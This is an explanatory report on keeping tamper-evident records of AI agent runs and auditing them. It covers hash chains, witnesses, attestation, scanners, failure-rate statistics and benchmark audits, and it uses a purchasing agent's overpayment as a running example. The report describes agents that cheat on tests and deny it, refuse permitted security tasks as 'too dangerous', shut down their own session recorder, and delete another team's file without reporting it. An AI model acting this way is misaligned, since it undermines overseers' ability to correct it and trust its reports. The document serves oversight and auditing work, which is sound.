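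Removing only the content of the faulty decision reduced accuracy to zero for every model. Zhu and Pu had built the runs in pairs that became identical without that content, so no reader could have done better than guess. The experiment therefore shows that such content can be necessary, but not how often real failures depend on it. Zhu and Pu also tested the models on 218 of the TraceElephant runs. The models found the decisive step in 10% to 24% of cases, and in none once the content was hidden. Zhu and Pu had shortened each request to 3,000 characters, which probably lowered the 10% to 24% figures.

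A thin record can also lead to a confident wrong answer. Zhu and Pu told the models to say the evidence was insufficient when it fitted two origins equally well. In the more detailed of these ambiguous records, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 12.5% of cases. More detail did not always help, as four of the five models did at least as well without the tools' inputs and changes of state. That may be a reason to show a model less of the record, but investigators can only choose what to show it if the full record was kept.

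### Where to record

**The agent's own account**, which includes its notes, final report and answers to later questions, is the easiest source to collect. It omits whatever the agent failed to notice, so the purchasing agent reported that all 40 payments were correct. If an investigator later asks the agent why it wrote "per unit", the answer is new text and may be a plausible guess based on the transcript the investigator already has. The account is worth keeping as a claim to compare with other evidence.

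**The scaffold** is the natural place to capture most of the record because it assembles the model's input and handles the tool calls. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity, is developing a common format for recording what agents do. Each call to an agent, model or tool becomes a "span", a timed entry linked to the others in the same run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's version, the model requested, the model that responded, and settings such as the temperature. But the system instructions, the messages to and from the model, and the tool definitions are "opt-in", so they are recorded only if someone chooses to include them.

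Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the text of a search and the documents it returns are also opt-in. Even with that option on, the recommended minimum for a document is an identifier and a relevance score. If the purchasing agent found the price list through a document search, its record could follow the conventions without containing the words "per box". Zhu and Pu's thin records included a version limited to basic fields that fit these conventions, so their result shows the risk of using the format sparsely, though it can hold much more. The format is also unfinished. It moved to a separate repository in June and still had no official release on 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026).

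A scaffold can miss what happens after it issues a command. If the agent runs a script that changes a hundred files, the scaffold may record only the command and whatever the script printed. Its log also comes from the vendor's software, which may have caused the failure.

**The operating system and network** provide records from outside the scaffold. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, which runs small, restricted programs inside the core of the operating system. Its recorder copies messages to and from the model where the computer handles them unencrypted, and logs the programs, files and network connections that the agent uses. It links the messages to this activity by timing, matching text and which program started which. Across three programming tasks, it slowed the agent by an average of 2.9%.

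System logs have the opposite weakness to scaffold logs. Without the model's messages, they show that a program changed a file, but not what the agent was trying to do. AgentSight combines system logs with the model's messages, but loses track of effects that begin after the agent exits, such as a job it scheduled for an hour later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attaching a label to each file and connection that the agent affects. The label identifies the exchange with the model that led to the action, and it passes to any program that later opens the file. In two demonstrations, Bao and colleagues used these labels to trace delayed effects back to their source, which increased running time by up to 8%. They have not measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or miss activity that the agent did cause.

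A recorder on the company's computer still can't capture what happens inside the bank's systems or reasoning that the model's developer never sends. If the vendor runs the agent on its own servers, the company may be unable to install a recorder. If the company can install one, it can check the vendor's log against the network copy of the model's input at step 31.

### Privacy, trade secrets and storage

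Storing every context separately takes a lot of space because each one repeats most of the last. Suppose each step of the purchasing run adds 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the scaffold drops nothing. The 120 contexts then contain

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 120) = 7.26 million tokens

or roughly 30 megabytes of plain text. That is trivial for one run but amounts to 30 terabytes for a million. Storing each new piece once takes only 120,000 tokens, about a sixtieth as much. A short list for each step can then show which pieces the model received, in what order and with what cuts.

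Privacy and trade secrets are harder to deal with. The contexts may contain customers' details or passwords, and OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to include personal data. The system prompt and scaffold code may be valuable to the vendor's competitors. Ezell and colleagues' answer is to separate what goes into an incident report from what developers and deployers keep for investigators who ask:

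| Material | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and anonymised identifiers |
| The system | Exact version, public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training and design documents, and a history of changes |
| Tools | Name, version, possible actions, access requirements | Each use, the errors, how the agent gained access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

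For severe incidents, they also want developers to provide secure access to the scaffold's code or the model itself. All this depends largely on voluntary cooperation, and they acknowledge that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from keeping detailed records. A full store of contexts also attracts thieves, so keeping one is risky as well as expensive.

Recording the material and redacting it when sharing is still better than never recording it, at least where the law and the company's contracts allow. Nobody could have known in advance that the words "per box" would matter. Passwords are an exception, since an investigator rarely needs the password itself and the recorder can replace it with a marker.

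The deletion schedule has to allow for failures that take time to appear. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues recommend a standard period that developers can extend for an investigation, with longer storage for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. If the glove supplier sends statements every three months, a developer that keeps data for 30 days could delete its copy before anyone notices the overpayment. The company would need to keep its own contexts for at least three months plus the time needed to investigate, subject to any legal limits. If it kept only the list of calls and payments, it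 could still find the 6,000-dollar transfer but might never learn why the agent wrote "per unit".

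## Making the record checkable by outsiders

Even if the company has kept the full text the model received at step 31, it could delete "per box" from its copy before showing it to the supplier. Cryptography can let the supplier check the file without trusting the company. The basic tools are cheap, but the company has to start using them before anyone knows there is a dispute.

### Hashes and hash chains

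A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Finding two different files with the same hash should be infeasible. If the supplier had the hash of the text the agent originally received, it could hash the company's copy and compare the two hashes.

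A hash depends on exact bytes, so even an extra space changes it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format that puts each record into a standard form before hashing it, so that two programs get the same hash from the same data.

Hashing each step separately would not reveal that someone had deleted a step or changed the order. A hash chain solves this by including each hash in the calculation of the next:

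*h*ᵢ = H(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

H is the hash function, entryᵢ is the record of step *i*, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. The last hash of the purchasing run, *h*₁₂₀, therefore depends on all 120 steps. If the company deletes "per box" from the input stored at step 31, *h*₃₁ no longer matches the entry. Correcting *h*₃₁ makes *h*₃₂ wrong, and so on through *h*₁₂₀, so the edit invalidates 90 hashes.

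However, anyone can recalculate the hashes. Sharif reports that preparing and hashing a record takes about 0.11 milliseconds, so after altering a record, the company could rebuild the rest of the chain in about ten milliseconds, and the new chain would pass every check. The company could also cut the chain off after step 95, just before the payment, and say that the recorder had crashed. If only the keeper holds the chain, checking it will reveal a careless edit or a disk fault, but not tampering by a keeper who knows how the chain works.

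### Signatures

To sign a record digitally, the signer uses a private key that they keep secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly those bytes, but it doesn't stop that person from signing a different version later. If the company holds the recorder's key, it can rebuild and re-sign the 90 altered records in about 0.2 seconds.

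Signatures help most when they come from someone outside the company. If the supplier had signed its price list, the company could not have removed "per box" without invalidating the signature. A signed confirmation from the bank would protect the record of the transfer in the same way.

Sharif recommends that a component separate from the agent write the records and sign them with its own key, because such a component "has no incentive to omit or alter records". This protects the record from the agent, which matters because one of the agents described earlier shut down the process recording its session. The software itself has no incentive to tamper with the record, but the company or vendor that runs it may have a strong one, and a separate recorder doesn't protect against that.

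### Lodging the latest hash with a witness

A witness, a party outside the keeper's control, makes a rebuilt chain detectable by storing the original chain's latest hash. *Halo-record*, a Help Net Security article about an open-source logging tool, says the witness needs the number of records and the latest hash. For the purchasing run these are 120 and *h*₁₂₀, which total less than 50 bytes and reveal nothing about the contents of the invoices. If the company later rebuilds its chain, the new chain will end in a different hash from the one the witness holds.

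If the company deposits the hash on the day of the run, it doesn't yet know about the overpayment and has no reason to falsify the record. By the time the supplier's statement arrives, the company can't change the record undetected. This method can't detect changes made before the deposit.

More frequent deposits leave less time for tampering but slow the agent down. Sharif estimates that each request to a timestamp authority, a service that signs a hash together with the current time, takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. A deposit after every step would therefore add 6 to 24 seconds to the purchasing run. A reasonable compromise would be one deposit before each irreversible action, such as a payment, and another at the end of the run.

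The witness should have no stake in the outcome and no ties to anyone who might be at fault. The company's auditor or insurer could fill this role. The supplier could also hold a copy of the hash. It has a stake in the outcome, but it could not use the hash to forge a different transcript.

A mismatch proves that the record has changed, but it doesn't show who changed it or why. Crashes and faulty storage can also break a chain. A hash can't restore missing records either. If the company deletes the whole transcript, the witness can show that 120 records once existed but not what they contained. Sharif therefore suggests that someone other than the agent's operator keep a second copy in storage that accepts new records but doesn't allow edits.

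### Checking one entry without reading the rest

A chain is awkward when an outsider needs only one step. To check step 31 against *h*₁₂₀, the supplier would need the 89 steps after it as well, including what the company pays other suppliers. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, whose hashes are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the top of the tree, called the root, is

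root = H(H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*))

To prove that the third entry is in the tree, the keeper gives the outsider that entry and the hashes *d* and H(*a*, *b*). The outsider hashes the entry to get *c*, combines it with *d*, combines the result with H(*a*, *b*), and compares the final hash with the root that the witness holds. This is called an inclusion proof, and the outsider never sees the other three entries.

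Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, proving one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Proving one of the purchasing run's 120 entries takes seven hashes.

However, hashes don't always keep the other entries secret. If an entry contains only a payment in whole dollars, a supplier could hash every amount up to 10,000 and look for a match. At the speed Sharif gives for SHA-256, this takes about a tenth of a second, so the draft's claim that such hashes cannot be reversed is too strong. Adding a random value to each entry before hashing prevents such guessing.

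A growing log needs a second kind of proof, to show that the keeper has only added entries and not changed old ones. Suppose the witness stored the root of the first four entries, R₄, and the log now has eight. The new root is

R₈ = H(R₄, R′)

where R′ is the root of the four new entries. The keeper supplies R′, and the witness checks that the formula gives R₈. If the keeper had changed the third entry, the old R₄ would no longer fit. This is a consistency proof, and for a log of a million entries it also takes about 20 hashes. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and Fournet (2026), in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, set out a standard way to encode both proofs.

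The web already uses logs like these for certificates, the files that let a browser check a website's identity. Laurie (2021) states in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the logs let a website's owner discover a false certificate but do not themselves prevent anyone from issuing one. An agent log needs someone with a similar reason to look, such as a supplier checking the entries about its own invoices.

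The operator of a log could still cheat by keeping two trees and showing one to the auditor and the other to the supplier. Each tree would pass its own checks. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) calls this equivocation. The auditor and supplier can detect it by comparing the signed roots they received. Two different signed roots for a log of the same length prove that the operator cheated. Where the stakes justify the expense, the company can also register its records with several independent logs.

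### Unaltered, complete, correctly dated and true

A record that passes all these checks can still mislead. Whether it is unaltered, whether it is complete, whether its dates are right and whether its statements were true when written are separate questions:

| Property | How the purchasing record could fall short | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | The company deletes "per box" months after the run | The hash held by the witness |
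| Complete | The recorder leaves out the approval at step 74 | An "approved" invoice with no matching step |
| Correctly dated | A manager authorises the payment afterwards and backdates the entry | An outside timestamp later than the transfer |
| True when written | The agent reports that it paid every invoice correctly | The bank's ledger and the invoices |

Cryptography helps most with showing that a record is unaltered, but only from the moment of deposit, and only while the hash function and keys remain secure. Some changes are legitimate. Birkholz and colleagues allow a log whose signing key has been stolen to return to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. A dishonest operator could invent a theft to remove recent entries, so outsiders need their own copies of the roots.

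A hash can't show that a record is complete, because it covers only what the recorder wrote down. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can refuse to register their records, or register only some. The company could run the agent three times and register only the best transcript. If it had to register the start of each run, before anyone knew the result, the abandoned attempts would still appear in the register.

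A stricter approach is to block any action that has not been recorded first. Birkholz and colleagues advise readers not to accept a signed statement without a receipt from a log they trust. A bank could likewise refuse any payment order that an agent had not already registered. This would catch a missing entry for step 96 but not for step 31, because there the agent only wrote in its own notes.

**Correctly dated.** An outside timestamp proves a record existed by a certain time, but the keeper could have written it long before. To show that an entry is not older than it claims, the recorder can include something nobody could have predicted, such as the latest signed receipt from the witness. An entry's place in a log is weaker evidence, because the keeper may not have registered its records in the order it wrote them.

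Sharif proposes that every record carry a label stating whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action, to distinguish a real authorisation from one written up later. But the recorder itself supplies the label, so an entry at step 96 labelled "pre-execution" would be convincing only if it also had an outside timestamp earlier than the bank's time for the transfer.

Cryptography cannot show that a record was true when it was written. Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer". In Sharif's sample log, a payment agent approves a transfer of 500 pounds with a confidence of 0.97. The purchasing agent could have logged the same confidence when it approved 6,000 dollars at step 74, and every hash and signature would still have been valid. Investigators can find the error only by comparing the record with sources that the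 agent did not write.

### Showing which model ran

If the purchasing record names a model version, that name came from the developer's server, so the log would look normal even if the developer had switched to a cheaper version without telling anyone. Two methods are meant to let an outsider check which model produced an output.

The first is remote attestation, which relies on trusted hardware. As the computer loads its software, a protected chip hashes it and signs the result with a key that should never leave the chip. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected values. If the hashes cover the model's weights, the outsider can confirm, without seeing the weights, that the same model ran each time. The same method can show which version of the recorder was running. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz,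 2026) proposes attaching this evidence to an agent's records.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 10% for typical language-model queries, mostly from moving data on and off the graphics chip. The harder problem is that the party under investigation may own the machine. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted attestation keys from servers through an inexpensive device attached to their memory. An owner with such a key could sign false measurements.

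The second method is a cryptographic proof of execution. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which, like a hash, fixes the weights without revealing them. For each output, the developer then produces a proof that running those weights on the stated input gives that output. The outsider can check the proof without trusting any hardware.

These proofs take much more computation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports needing up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof was under 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes a step, the purchasing run would take 30 hours to prove, and a larger model or longer inputs would increase that. Newer methods may be faster. For now it makes more sense to prove a few disputed steps than a whole run, provided the developer has kept the exact inputs and settings.

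Either method could rule out a secret change of model as the explanation for the mistake at step 31. If the right model received "per box" and wrote "per unit", the evidence would confirm that but would not explain why the model made the mistake.

### The 2026 proposals for agent records

No agreed standard yet covers the records of AI agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, accepts proposals as Internet-Drafts, which expire after at most six months. Sharif's format and the architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz are both individual drafts that the IETF has not endorsed. Version 01 of the format is dated 19 August 2026, and version 01 of the architecture is dated 7 September 2026.

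*Agent Audit Trail* is the more detailed of the two. It specifies the fields of each record, the hash chain and optional signatures. Sharif estimates that the total overhead, including signing, is about 2 milliseconds per record, or a quarter of a second for 120 records. It forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and stores their hashes instead. This protects personal data, but the words "per box" would have to be kept in a separate store. Without that store, the log would prove only that the agent had received some text at step 30.

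Deletion is another weak point in the format. When privacy law requires a keeper to erase a record, a "tombstone" replaces it and keeps the old hash so that a checker can accept the broken link. The tombstone also keeps the original signature, which no longer matches the changed content. Nothing in it proves who erased the record or whether the stated reason is genuine. A company could remove an embarrassing step this way, and an outsider would see that a record was erased but not what it contained.

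Kühlewind and Birkholz focus on who keeps the records. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight, the request passes through the agents of a booking agency and an airline, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user can't tell which agent was at fault. Under the proposed architecture, the user's software, the agents and the outside services would each record their own part. These records, linked by a shared identifier, would cover conversations, actions, transfers of authority and changes in permission.

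In the purchasing run, the company's instruction, the agent's payment order and the bank's confirmation would then come from different recorders, so no single party could rewrite the whole record. Kühlewind and Birkholz say the design does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators in every role conspiring. The shared identifier also creates a privacy risk, because it lets others follow a user's activity from one service to the next.

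In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on the subject (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The draft charter, reproduced in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (Brooks, 2026), promised common data formats and extensions to existing protocols but no auditing policies. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

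The supply-chain architecture by Birkholz and colleagues became an IETF Proposed Standard in June 2026. It was designed for software supply chains, but its logs accept signed statements of any kind, so a company could use one to register the hash of an agent's run. How to describe the run itself is still an open question. By 23 November, the IETF's list of documents connected with this work, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, contained 39 related drafts and other papers, 15 with "agent" in the title.

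Even before one of these formats becomes standard, a company can hash each finished transcript, send the 32-byte hash to its auditor the same day, and keep the file unchanged.

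## Finding the failed runs among thousands

A company that keeps every transcript will soon have more than anyone can read. Suppose the purchasing agent has completed 10,000 runs like the one with the gloves. The company wants a list of the failed runs to recover its money, and an estimate of the failure rate to decide whether to keep using the agent. Kirgis and colleagues point out that these two aims require different standards of proof. People can check each suspicious run by hand before adding it to the list, so the main danger there is missing a failed run. False alarms matter as much as misses when the company estimates a rate.

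The log-analysis guide by Dubois and colleagues, who work at AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the evaluation group METR and several other organisations, has seven steps. Applied to this archive, they might look like this:

| Step | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Find out how often the agent pays the wrong amount |
| 2. Prepare a database | Store the 10,000 transcripts with each run's outcome, length and model version |
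| 3. Explore the logs | Read a varied sample by hand |
| 4. Refine the question | Ask whether the agent approved an invoice despite a mismatch in the totals |
| 5. Develop a scanner | Write a rule, or instructions for a language model, that detects such approvals |
| 6. Validate the scanner | Compare its verdicts with people's |
| 7. Use the results | Recover the money, estimate the rate, repair the agent |

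Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs at step 2 of their example, but a search for failures should keep them. A run that crashed halfway may have sent some payments and not others. Leaving such runs out would also lower the measured failure rate without making the agent any safer.

### Choosing which transcripts to read

A scanner checks only for problems that someone has thought of, so people have to read some transcripts first. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing them partly by outcome, including passes, failures, and tasks that the agent solves on only some attempts. Length is another guide, since a run that stopped near its step limit may point to a broken tool, and a success in very few steps may be a shortcut. Odd patterns are also worth checking, such as an agent that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones. Kirgis and colleagues searched for tasks that almost every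 agent failed and that the more capable agents failed more often, because the tasks themselves may be faulty.

Reviewers can cover more transcripts in the same time if they read only the start and end of some. This would work badly for the purchasing run, which begins normally and ends with a confident report. Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading about five turns on either side of a moment of interest. If the company did this for every approval, its reviewers would see the mismatch at step 74.

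A sample chosen this way is good for discovering kinds of failure, but it can't show how often the agent fails. If the company reads its 100 longest runs and finds 20 failures, it can't conclude that the agent fails 20% of the time. To estimate the failure rate, it needs a random sample or a way to adjust for the overrepresentation of long runs.

### Why a keyword search fell short

In the guide's worked example, Dubois and colleagues investigated agents' disappointing score on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level security challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. They read low-scoring transcripts and found that some agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" and others had stopped halfway. An agent that refuses gets the same zero as one that lacks the skill, so the score could have understated the models' abilities.

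To see how common refusals were, they searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases but missed others because the models worded their refusals differently, especially across model generations. Some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. A longer list of phrases would catch more refusals but also raise more false alarms, such as an agent reporting that it was "not able" to connect to a server.

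They then had a language model read each transcript and give it one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) or critical refusal (never attempting the task). The model needed the whole transcript because an agent can refuse at first and comply later. On the first small batches, the model sometimes continued the security challenge instead of grading the transcript, so they made its role clearer in the prompt.

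Model-based scanners also sometimes report content that is not in the transcript, so Dubois and colleagues advise making them cite the passage they rely on. They tend to overlook things in the middle of long texts, which is a reason to split a transcript into parts when the question allows it. A scanner may also need access to the intended solution to recognise cheating.

Rules are still the better choice when a failure leaves an exact trace, such as the message "command not found" when a program is missing. In the company's archive, a rule could compare each bank transfer with the quantity ordered multiplied by the agreed price. It would catch the glove payment if it took the price from the supplier's list, not the agent's notes. A language model could then look for runs in which the agent noticed a discrepancy and explained it away. Dubois and colleagues recommend running several methods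 side by side and reading the runs on which they disagree.

Asking an agent whether it did anything wrong is an unreliable way to find failed runs. When AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

### Comparing the scanner with human labels

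The company has to know how often a scanner is wrong before relying on it. Dubois and colleagues report that their refusal scanner scored 0.998 on F1, which combines the share of real cases a scanner finds with the share of its flags that are correct. It also chose the right label out of the four 99.0% of the time. These results are excellent, but the guide is unclear about what produced them. It describes a validation set of 25% of an archive of 1,247 transcripts, but gives the set's size as 400, which would be 32%. It also names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the scanner.

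The validation showed that the definitions didn't cover agents that abandoned the task, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the computer was faulty. Dubois and colleagues added this behaviour to "indirect refusal" and compared the scanner with the validation set again. Labels used to correct a scanner can't independently measure how good the corrected version is, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend a final check on transcripts that weren't used to design the scanner.

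One careful person can label an objective event such as a failed tool call, but judgements of harm or quality need several people because they will often disagree. Ideally, none of them should see the scanner's verdict before judging. In *EvilGenie* (2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on and compared three ways of detecting the cheating: hidden tests, a check for edits to the test files, and a language model acting as judge. The judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous.

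Less clear-cut questions give worse results. Kirgis and colleagues asked two models which of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline were faulty, and compared the answers with their own list of 25. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 but also flagged 12 sound tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged nine. The list itself is open to dispute. A team at Amazon had separately checked the same tasks, and the two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 (kappa 0.64). Kirgis and colleagues also made their list after the models' first pass, so the models' answers may have influenced it.

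Planting loopholes in tasks avoids some of these disputes. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, did this with terminal tasks so that a program can tell whether an agent used a loophole. Running a scanner over the transcripts would show how many of these cheats it catches, though it might do worse on cheats that nobody had anticipated.

### From flagged runs to a failure rate

Suppose the company's scanner flags 300 of the 10,000 runs, or 3%. In validation, it caught 80% of the real failures, which is its sensitivity (Se), and correctly passed 98% of the sound runs, which is its specificity (Sp). With *p* for the true failure rate, the flagged runs consist of the failures that the scanner catches and the sound runs that it flags by mistake:

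flagged rate = *p* × Se + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flagged rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) ≈ 1.3%

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. The approximate numbers of runs are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 103 | 25 | 128 |
| Sound runs | 197 | 9,675 | 9,872 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

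Only about a third of the flagged runs are real failures. The scanner wrongly flags 2% of sound runs, but there are 77 sound runs for every failed one, so false alarms outnumber the failures it catches. If the company published the flagged share, 3% of all runs, as its agent's failure rate, the figure would be more than double the true rate.

The corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. It would be 2.5% at a specificity of 0.99 and zero at 0.97. Suppose the company had estimated specificity from 300 sound runs, of which the scanner wrongly flagged six. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate would be about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 3%. Dubois and colleagues list the right size for a validation set as an open question. When failures are this rare, the formula needs more than a few hundred labels to be useful.

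The company would also have to repeat the validation whenever it changed the scanner's model. Changing the purchasing agent's model can also make the scanner less reliable, as the refusal example shows, because the new model may fail, or describe its failures, in ways the scanner doesn't recognise.

### When a search finds nothing

Now suppose that people read 300 runs chosen at random and find no failures. If the true rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be

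P(no failures in 300 runs) = (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

At a failure rate of 1%, the probability of a clean sample is still about 5%. The sample therefore can't rule out a rate just under 1%, which would mean nearly 100 failures in the whole archive. After *n* runs without a failure, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs, the company would need about 30,000 clean runs.

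The rule assumes that the runs are independent and that the readers would have noticed every failure. If they notice only 80% of failures, the limit after 300 runs rises from 1% to 1.25%.

The company could also use the rule to estimate the failure rate without knowing the scanner's exact specificity. It could read all 300 flagged runs, which would confirm the 103 real failures, and then a random 300 of the 9,700 that the scanner passed. Only about 0.26% of those are failures, so the sample would probably contain one or none. If it contained none, the rule would give an upper limit of about 97 missed failures. After reading 600 transcripts, the company would then know that the total was between 103 and 200, or 1% to 2% of all runs. It would also have a list of failures confirmed by people, which is easier to defend to a supplier or an auditor than a scanner's results.

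To estimate the scanner's accuracy from those 600 labels, the company should give each unflagged run about 32 times the weight of a flagged one, because flagged runs make up half of the sample but only 3% of the archive. Without weights, the labels would give a misleading specificity of about 60%. Dubois and colleagues recommend drawing validation samples from every category that the scanner assigns, so anyone who follows their guide will need weights of this kind.

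### Benchmark results that changed after people read the logs

Errors in scoring can distort a benchmark in either direction. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases that people found by reading logs, including these:

| Test | What the logs revealed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST, METR's set of long tasks | A scoring bug | Understated Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% |
| CORE-Bench, on reproducing published research | The grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers | Understated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% |
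| A cybersecurity test | Missing Python packages | Installing them raised performance by 10% |
| SWE-Bench, on repairing software | Agents could read later versions of the code in the project's history | Overstated the ability to fix bugs |
| Web research tests | Agents found the test's own answers online and copied them | Overstated the ability to do research |

Their own study of τ-Bench Airline led to a larger revision, which nearly doubled the average score. In one of the 25 faulty tasks, the grader rejected correct actions because it mishandled data types. The averages before and after the correction imply that agents solved the faulty tasks on all five attempts only about 1.6% of the time. Removing tasks because agents fail them would raise the score on any test, so the revision has to be justified by the specific fault in each task, not by the size of the increase.

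Kirgis and colleagues also found differences between models that did not show up in their scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press for something the policy forbade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

Cheating can change a result just as much. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but they cheated in 37.1% of those passes, for example by searching the web for a published solution or reading the file that held the answer. Excluding those passes, the success rate was 26.1%.

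Earlier audits had found far less cheating, in 0.3% of logs in one case and 3.4% of successful runs in another. The 0.3% is a share of all runs, so it isn't directly comparable with the newer figure of 37.1% of passes. As a share of all runs, the newer figure is about 15%, some 50 times as high. Kouremetis concludes that the earlier figures badly understated the problem, though some of the gap could also come from differences in the models or in their access to the web. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure.

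### What Gray Swan's cheating rates can support

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The results include:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
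| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating broadly, to include both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to get the job done. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and reported nothing. Faisal describes the cheating rates as shares of scenarios, but that can't be right, because a single scenario out of 25 is already 4%.

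The scenarios fall into 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Repeated runs show how consistently a model behaves in one situation but reveal little about how it would behave in a different one. For comparing models, the sample size is therefore closer to 25 than to the total number of runs, and perhaps smaller if scenarios in the same environment are alike.

A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would have a rate of 4%, so a single scenario could account for the entire gap of 3.3 percentage points between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. It would take at least 12 scenarios to produce the gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The tracker is good evidence that Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 behave differently on Gray Swan's tasks, but weak evidence about the order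 of the models near the top.

The rates don't measure how often an agent would cheat in a particular company's work. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios rather than sampling them at random from a company's tasks. Even with a random sample, a model that cheated in none of the 25 scenarios could still cheat in up to about 11% of similar ones, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, which is sensible but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether they would have called the same runs cheating. The firm pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

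A company choosing a model for its purchasing agent could reasonably use the tracker to rule out the models with the highest rates. The company would still have to examine runs on its own invoices to learn how often the agent pays the wrong amount.

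## Locating the step where a run went wrong

Once the company knows that the glove run failed, it has to search 120 steps for the cause. Researchers call this task failure attribution, which means naming the step that caused the failure and, in a team of agents, also the agent. Doing it by hand is slow. Labelling 170 failed runs for *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) took 62.5 hours, and labellers typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on each of the longer runs in *LongRCA Bench*. Language models read much faster, but on long runs they usually name the wrong step. People also often disagree about which step caused the failure, partly because "the step where the run went wrong" can mean several things.

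### Four possible answers

Suppose the purchasing agent had also made a mistake that it later repaired. At step 12 it recorded the wrong quantity for another invoice, and at step 20 it noticed and corrected the entry. Four common definitions would then pick four different steps:

| What the investigator looks for | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake | 12 | The agent had the right quantity in view and recorded the wrong one |
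| Earliest decisive error that nobody repaired | 31 | The note "30 dollars per unit" led to the overpayment |
| First visible sign of failure | 74 | The invoice total and the expected total disagree |
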